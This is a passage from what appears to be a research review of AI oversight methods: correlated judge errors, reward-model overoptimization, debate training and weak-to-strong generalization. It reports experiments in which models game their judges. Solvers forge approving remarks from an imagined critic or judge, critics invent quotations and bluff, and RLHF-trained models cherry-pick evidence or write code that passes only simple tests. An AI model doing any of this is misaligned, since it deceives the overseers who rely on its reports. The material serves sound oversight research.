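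Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this trend. If a test has the wrong key for 4% of its questions, a model marked wrong on 40% of the test owes at most 10% of its errors to those keys. For a model marked wrong on only 10%, the share could be as high as 40%. Two good models would give the same correct answer to those questions, and the test would count this as a shared mistake. The growing similarity is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

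Gorbett and colleagues measured how much shared error matters in practice by asking pairs of models whether the same claims were true. They used 15 openly available models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. That figure fell to 9.1% when the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors were at least as correlated between models.

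Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer who needs a second reviewer should measure how often the two models accept the same false claims rather than assume that using different families is enough.

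That measurement normally needs an answer key, which may not exist when overseeing a stronger model. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about two claims that cannot both be true, such as 61 being less than 72 and 61 being greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. On three sets of questions, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2–11% false. It misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer, and more capable models will probably contradict themselves less often.

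The study used fixed claims and turned off the models' reasoning. The researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text another model wrote, as a critic does.

### Panels of AI judges

As the voting formula under assumption 5 implies, correlated errors also limit what extra judges can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on the average correlation ρ between their errors:

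Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. Using only the best judge from each family gave 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also gave 1.9, so it did not make them more independent.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentences. On one set it scored 84.2%, compared with 77.7% for the panel's majority vote. This does not quite show that a developer should replace a panel with one judge, because identifying the best judge requires an answer key.

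Agreement among the nine judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in the main test and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The correct answer in these tests was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a different task with definite answers.

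If AI judges' errors keep becoming more alike, panels of them will become less useful. At a correlation of 0.6, nine judges would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. The claim that a larger panel of AI judges makes verdicts much more reliable is therefore unlikely to survive a capability jump, and it barely holds today. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide about twice as many independent votes as AI panels on the same sentences. This is a reason to keep some human judges, as in the group discussions that Carro and colleagues tested.

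### Using the previous generation as critic

A developer who doesn't fully trust a new model might use its predecessor as the critic. The predecessor has a longer record of use, but it is less capable and often comes from the same developer, with similar training data.

Suppose the old model gets 20% of problems wrong and the new one 5%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 1% of problems, and the old model could potentially catch four-fifths of the new one's errors. But the old model may also fail on every problem the new one gets wrong. In that case both fail on 5% of problems, and the old model would catch none of the new one's errors if it relied on its own answers.

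The correlation between two models' errors can understate their shared blind spots. If the old model has an error rate of 20%, the new one has a rate of 5%, and the old model makes every error the new one makes, the correlation is only 0.46, because the old model also makes many errors that the new one doesn't. A developer who saw that figure might conclude that the models were fairly independent. The share of the new model's errors that the old one catches is a better measure.

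An older model can also reject correct answers that it would not have produced itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, the grades were too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones. If a developer trained a new model on such grades, the training would penalise correct answers to questions the older model got wrong.

Both calculations assume that a critic can catch only errors it would not make itself. Elasky and colleagues' results are more hopeful, since models recognised many wrong answers to the kinds of problems they often failed to solve. Running code can also expose a bug that neither model noticed, although a shared blind spot can still affect which tests the critic thinks to run. Critique by an older model should therefore hold up better for code than for business strategy or research plans, where a critic has little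 to run.

Researchers do not yet know whether models from the previous generation can catch enough of a new model's errors. They could test this by having several generations of critics review the newest model's answers to problems with known solutions. They should report how often each critic rejects a correct answer and what share of the newest model's own errors it catches, since planted bugs may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Repeating the test with each new release would show whether the share caught by a critic one generation behind stays stable or shrinks.

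## What happens when models are trained to win over the judge

Most of the debaters, consultants and critics discussed so far were ordinary models following a prompt. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Such training violates assumption 4, that the model has not been trained to win over this judge.

### How a small error becomes a large one

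Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but contain a trick that earns full marks from the judge, such as a false claim to have checked the result. A developer who takes one answer at random has a 1% chance of getting one of these answers. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 answers, the chance is over 99%. Keeping the highest-scoring answer makes a rare error the usual result, even though the judge is no worse than before.

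Researchers call this kind of selection best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, tricks that work also become more frequent on new questions.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far answers can be optimized for a judge's score before they get worse. The judges were reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as true quality. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences and acted as judges.

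As optimization continued, the judge's scores kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves:

Best-of-N: true quality = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors use it up. For best-of-N, d² = log N − (N − 1)/N. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results:

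| Answers the judge chooses from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted well. The peak rose smoothly as the judge got larger. The effect of more preference data was less regular, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for it. Developers therefore can't use the formulas to predict how far extra human feedback would move the peak.

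Random errors alone would not make quality fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the variance of quality, each extra point of score still means 0.8 more points of quality on average. Quality fell in the experiment, so the judges' errors must have done more harm than this kind of noise would.

One result is mildly reassuring about stronger models. When Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same judge, true quality peaked at almost the same distance d from the starting model for both. The larger model gained less from the training but did not exploit the judge more. This is weak evidence about a model that can work out how its judge reasons, because the comparison covered only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

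True quality also rises and then falls under training methods that skip the separate reward model and learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods well, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true quality.

### When people are the judges

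A model that fools a reward model might still not fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to score well on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to check the answers. The 35 people who checked the story answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who checked the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them.

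| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

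The models' actual correctness barely changed. On the stories, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. On the programming problems, training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones, and its code was more difficult to read.

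The story results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model in training usually could not know the right answer, and the reward model judging it could not have recognised that answer because it never saw the story.

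Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer base model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the story information again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and there was still no reward hacking, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text. They found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to the evidence for how strongly ordinary training has that effect.

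The sizes in the table are therefore a poor basis for a forecast, at least for the stories. But the failed replication suggests that training is more likely to favour honest answers when the model can find the truth and the judge can recognise it. After a capability jump, the model will find more right answers, but a fixed judge will be able to recognise a smaller share of them.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

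Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study is the most direct test of whether a critic can protect a judge during training. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker judge, which they froze so that it never learned from its mistakes. They used problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and split them evenly between training and validation. They used the known answers to measure accuracy, but to reward the model only in the runs that set the ceiling.

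One model played both solver and critic, with separate prompts. Each player could reason privately before writing the text that the judge and the other player saw. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw only the solver's text.

The baseline solver soon learned to write remarks as if they came from the judge or a critic, although no critic took part. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

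In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile one at a time, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It got 2⁷ = 128 by assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may type some older letters before it arrives. The solver's solution then included invented comments from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic good. The real judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted the answer.

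Kenton and colleagues tracked such failures with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), calculated from the judge's verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the right and wrong answers the judge approves, and FN and TN are the right and wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. If the solver learns to get 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones approved, its reward rises from 80 to 96 approvals, while the MCC falls to 0.24.

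In the baseline, the reward rose while the MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. One version of its prompt told it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but training removed the effect of that instruction because the critic's reward depended only on how many votes the solver lost.

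Part of the extra stability may come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. If hacking starts after a certain amount of learning, slower training alone would delay it. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate itself. But slower training does not easily explain why debate also reached a higher peak.

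### What "45% of the gap" means

The reported share divides debate's gain in peak accuracy over the single-player baseline by the gain from training on correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% figure uses the baseline as its lower anchor, so it measures what the critic adds to training with the same judge. The usual weak-to-strong calculation instead uses the judge's own score on the validation problems, 66.70%. With that anchor, debate recovers 76% of the gap and the baseline recovers 56%. Both anchors are valid, but a reader who compares the 45% with a PGR from a weak-to-strong paper will underrate the debate result.

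Because the gap is small, the percentage is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the ceiling were one point lower, the percentage would be 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Developers need an answer key to find the peak, and they would not have one on the tasks where oversight matters most. Without an answer key, they might keep training the baseline long after its accuracy had begun to fall. Debate's stability is therefore more important than its two-point advantage at the peak, as Kenton and colleagues also conclude.

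### Weaker judges and misleading players

To widen the capability gap, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver then hacked the judge faster in the baseline. Debate with one critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further, so that accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the normal judge. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, whose performance was already stable.

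The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. The critic relied mainly on bluffs when facing the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. In the version with a rebuttal, the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, although the judge's short evaluations returned to the mathematics.

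The normal judge was harder to bluff. In one published transcript, the critic attacked a correct solution to a logarithm problem by claiming that it mishandled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the complaint. Bluffing seems to work when the judge cannot or does not check the argument this way. A person judging a much stronger model may be unable to check its arguments, however long they think.

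In another set of runs, a prompt told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first the solver obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. After training, it solved problems about as well as a solver with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that giving a correct solution was an easier way to win.

With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to push for the wrong verdict, and training did not correct this. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge continued to accept. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as before.

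These runs show that rewards can override misalignment that comes from a prompt, which is a mild kind. The researchers did not test models that had learned misleading behaviour in training, leaving that to future work. The result also depends on correct solutions being the easier way to win, which may no longer be true for problems the judge cannot check.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

All of these results depend on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The main runs set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. Even at 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers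 restrict the players.

A word limit addresses one known weakness of the judge, but it does not prevent invented quotations, which fit easily into 100 words. It may also become more of a drawback as models improve, since a subtle error in a long proof can take more than 150 words to explain. A developer would then have to choose between a limit too short for the critic to explain the error and one long enough for it to manipulate the judge.

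Even an honest critic may have trouble persuading the judge. The researchers trained one critic on correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

Other ways of protecting the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, the solver hacked it faster than in the baseline. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made hacking worse. In preliminary runs, adding a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic.

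### Other experiments with optimized debaters

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which reinforcement learning on mathematics debates made the solver more accurate while judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver, a Qwen model, could solve most of the problems from the start. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own design did not need this artificial handicap.

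The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the solver can improve as long as right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average. Suppose a judge at first accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to intimidate the judge into rejecting most answers, it accepts 15% and 5%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, but right answers still receive more reward, so the solver can keep improving. The judge is now nearly useless to a person who relies on its verdicts, because it rejects 85% of correct work.

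The research group Arcadia Alignment tested optimization without training any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. A weaker model was asked whether each solution was correct, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". The researchers could favour the solutions that scored highest, the critiques that lowered the score most, or both.

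Favouring the solutions the judge liked made the selected programs less accurate but raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic counteracted the judge hacking on the programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on the programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

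This last result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, picking from at most 20 solutions at a time, while reinforcement learning gives a solver thousands of steps to learn what a fixed critic misses. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so the solver cannot learn a trick that works on all of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did.

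One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how hard it is to tell a good critique from a merely persuasive one. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. The formula gives 6 for a walk that starts in the middle of a line of three points. One critique included this case but also gave 6 as the true value, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique put the true value at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of the second critique, but did not notice that its calculation was wrong.

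*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gives the most favourable result for trained debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used preferred and rejected arguments to train models to argue assigned sides of questions about stories. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but not as consultants got better at persuading. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed consultants about 90% of the time. The new study therefore used a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, and debate kept its advantage.

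| Experiment | Optimization | Right answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, with a word limit for the critic | Peak two points higher, then stable | Stable for much longer than without a critic |
| Concurrent mathematics experiment | Reinforcement learning | More frequent | Increasingly misled by the critic |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N, no training | More frequent with a critic, little gain from stronger critiques | Critic counteracts hacking on programs and proofs |
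| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Learning from preferred arguments | Assigned, so not an outcome | More accurate with better debaters |

The last experiment differs from the others in two ways that probably helped the judge. The debaters could pass on facts by quoting a story, and they had matching roles, so the side with the right answer could use any rhetorical trick the other side could. When a critic is rewarded for every rejection, no opponent has the same tricks available, especially if the critic speaks last. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used prompted critics and did not study training, so its gains do not show which pattern to expect from training.

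### Which result a wider gap favours

Kenton and colleagues studied a modest capability gap between two models from the same family. When they weakened the judge, the critic started fabricating claims and the judge believed them, much as in the concurrent experiment. If the judge stays the same, a wider gap therefore makes the critic more likely to exploit it. The solver may still improve for a time, as long as right answers continue to receive more reward than wrong ones.

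The outlook is better, though less certain, if the judge is the previous generation of the model, because the judge then improves with each generation. Simple tricks may fool it less often, and it may need less protection from long critiques. But the solver and critic improve too, and nobody has yet repeated this training over several generations to see which side gains an advantage.

A model trained long enough against a fixed, imperfect judge will start to exploit it, and this finding is likely to survive a jump in capability. It has appeared with GPT-3 and Gemini 2.5, under several optimization methods. The exceptions, such as the puzzles and the corrected story experiment, show that when right answers are the easiest way to win approval, the harm may come late or not appear during a given run.

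The finding that debate slows judge hacking survives only if the judge can check the critic's claims and the rules keep the critic from winning with false ones. A word limit was enough for today's judge on mathematics problems. Penalising false objections in the reward would address the problem more directly, but someone has to identify them, and on the hardest tasks this may be as difficult as judging the answer.

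No one yet knows whether the two-point gain at the peak will grow, shrink or reverse. To find out, researchers could keep one judge and train successively stronger models against it, with and without a critic, at the same learning rate. They would need to report the judge's two kinds of error separately, because a solver that fools the judge increases wrong approvals and a critic that fools it increases wrong rejections.

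## Weak-to-strong training and what the strong model must already know

Debate and critique try to improve the judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong training trains the strong model on the supervisor's flawed labels. It depends on assumption 6, that the strong model already represents the right answer. A capability jump could help, because a stronger model will have learned more in pretraining, but labels from a much weaker supervisor may not be enough to bring that knowledge out.

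### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a small model labels science claims as true or false and gets 20% of them wrong. A strong model trained on these labels could learn to reproduce the mistakes. But if the strong model learned in pretraining to tell true science claims from false ones, that distinction already fits 80% of the labels. Using it takes only a small change to the model, while matching the other 20% means learning many exceptions. In a short training run, the strong model tends to start using the distinction before it learns the exceptions.

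The student's accuracy depends on the pattern of errors in the labels. If the errors are random, every claim has an 80% chance of carrying the right label, so the best guess for each claim is the truth, and a student with enough examples could approach 100% accuracy. If the small model instead mislabels the longest fifth of the claims, the errors follow a simple rule, and the student matches the labels best by repeating those errors.

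Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but soon learned to reproduce errors on the longest questions. Labels from a real small model gave a result in between, with students improving at first and then starting to copy its mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points over the end of training, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

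### Three kinds of task, three trends

Burns and colleagues first published their results in December 2023. They used base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the largest had about ten million times as much as the smallest. The tasks were of three kinds:

- 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all turned into yes-or-no questions.
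- Chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best next move.
- Reward modelling, with the conversations and human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but PGR varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Trend as the student grows and the supervisor stays the same | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
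| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | Falls | A chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low | More pretraining on the same conversations, without the ratings |

The most useful part of the table is the trend for a fixed supervisor, because a capability jump makes the student larger and leaves the supervisor unchanged. That trend is encouraging for the language tasks but discouraging for the chess puzzles. Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers would use the method, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not represent human preferences clearly enough for weak labels to bring them out.

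Beating the supervisor is also weak evidence that the training helped. On the chess puzzles, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without training on the weak labels. PGR can't detect this, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

The language tasks were easy in another way. On many of them, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after training on thousands of correct labels. Because five examples were enough to bring out what the models knew, those tasks are a mild test of weak supervision.

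### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss rewards the student for trusting its own judgement when it disagrees with the supervisor:

Loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from a target. The student's own verdict is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stays there.

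This is the same as training the student on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and the student predicts it is false. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student towards "false". Even a certain supervisor could raise the target only to 0.25. After the first fifth of training, the weak labels can therefore no longer override a large student's answer on any single question. By then the student has used them to find a concept, and the rest of training mostly strengthens that concept, whatever it is.

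That explains why the method helped most when the gap between the weak and strong models was wide, and slightly hurt small students, whose own predictions were not much better than the labels. It also makes the method more dependent on assumption 6, because if the student has learned the wrong concept, the loss will reinforce it.

The loss also uses information that a developer may not have. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half the examples in each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. A developer looking for rare acts of sabotage in code written by a model would not know what share to use. The researchers also checked their methods against correct answers while developing them, although they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until the end.

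### Two ways in which the experiment may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated the errors of small models. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But pretraining had not taught these students to predict a small model's answers, whereas it does teach language models to predict vast amounts of human writing. A very capable model could predict how a human supervisor would label each example and give that label, even when it could give the correct one.

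To test how much imitation could matter, the researchers made it trivial: in every question, they stated the supervisor's label and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since no real student would read the supervisor's answer in the question, but it shows that a student with plenty of knowledge can gain almost nothing from weak labels if they are easy enough to copy.

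Extrapolating from small-model supervisors to human ones is risky because the trends for their errors are opposite. As students grew, they became worse at copying small models, which probably raised PGR. With human supervisors, growth could make copying easier and so lower PGR. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training helps less when the two models make similar mistakes.

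The other warning is that GPT-4's pretraining data probably included science questions much like those in the tests, along with human-written answers. A superhuman model may have abilities that it developed through practice and that no text describes, and these could be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues checked this with DINO image models, which had learned from pictures without labels. An older model, AlexNet, identified 56.6% of test images correctly and supplied the weak labels. Simple classifiers trained on top of two DINO models with these labels reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model learned without labels. But the categories were everyday ones that people invented and can recognise, so the test is weaker evidence about concepts that no person has.

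### When theory predicts a gain

Several proofs describe when a student will beat its teacher. They concern much simpler models than GPT-4, so they are better for identifying the conditions that matter than for predicting a percentage.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number and proved that:

Student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

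The misfit is how far the trained student's predictions still are from the teacher's labels, measured the same way as the errors. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, so if the teacher's average squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

A developer can measure misfit without an answer key, but a large misfit is a sign of success only if the student can represent the truth. The proof assumes that it can, which is assumption 6 in mathematical form. If it can't, the student may disagree with the labels because of its own mistakes.

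Other work explains why a student fails to copy its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a student with no more capacity than its teacher cannot reproduce the teacher exactly from a limited number of labelled examples. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that when data are abundant, a student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Both results fit the experiments on early stopping and suggest that collecting more weak labels or training for longer can reduce the benefit of weak-to-strong training.

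How much a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates variance, which comes from the particular examples the teacher learned from, from bias, which is systematic. If the teacher's errors are mostly variance, a student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data increase. The student can reduce bias too, but only under further conditions. A misconception shared by all human supervisors is bias, so averaging over more people would not remove it.

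*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, in a favourable case, the student's error scales with the square of the teacher's error. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.5 could only produce a student with an error of 0.25. This is the best possible rate, and the paper also identifies conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher. Weak-to-strong training may therefore help least when the supervisor makes the most errors.

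### How much pretraining the student needs

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) models a task as a hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which will be almost at right angles to the correct one. For hard concepts, it then fails to find the correct direction even when every label is right.

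Pretraining, in this model, finds the strongest pattern in unlabelled data. If that pattern lies close enough to the correct direction, weak labels pull the student closer still, until it reaches a plateau. The bound on the plateau is:

Remaining error = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ is the supervisor's systematic bias, μ is how strongly the correct direction attracts the student, and δ and G describe the step size and training noise. Doubling the supervisor's bias quadruples the second term. More pretraining gives the student a better starting point but does not appear in the formula, so in this model a stronger student does not escape the bias of an unchanged supervisor.

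Yao and colleagues then tested real models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models of about 1 billion parameters supervised them on choosing the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did beat it, and their results improved before levelling off.

The best predictor of success in weak-to-strong training was how accurately a simple classifier could predict the right answer from the strong model's internal activity. In one comparison, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation, and it predicted gains better than pretraining loss did. Part of this link came from the experimental setup, because the students were themselves simple classifiers attached to frozen models. The link may be weaker when training changes the whole model. The rapid recent fall in pretraining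 loss at OpenAI is not evidence that weak labels will work better on its next model.

Later stages of training also affect what a student can learn from weak supervision. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves for small networks that weak labels can bring out a feature learned in pretraining without destroying the model's other abilities. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a base model with 3 billion parameters failed to generalize when trained by reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards it produced without correct answers. It succeeded in all three cases after extra pretraining on the subject and training on written-out reasoning. A developer who finds no gain from weak supervision may therefore have a student that is large enough but lacks preparation.

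### Giving the weak supervisor a debate to read

The methods so far leave the weak labels unchanged. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried to improve the labels first in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Two copies of a strong model, Qwen-14B, debated each question for three turns. A weaker model, Qwen-7B, learned to answer the questions using the debates, then labelled new examples for the strong model. In the full method, four weak models each read a different debate, and the researchers averaged their answers.

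| Accuracy on | Weak model | Ordinary weak-to-strong training | With debates, one supervisor | With debates, four supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Human preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

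The full method raised performance gap recovered (PGR) from 30–51% to 57–77%, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. On the preference task, even the ceiling accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the PGR of 70% means almost nothing.

Debate with a single supervisor added at most 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from having four supervisors, and the improvement was largest when they read different debates. Lang and colleagues did not compare this with four supervisors who read no debates, so it is unclear how much debate itself contributed. Debate also beat assigned consultancy, but the consultant had one turn instead of three.

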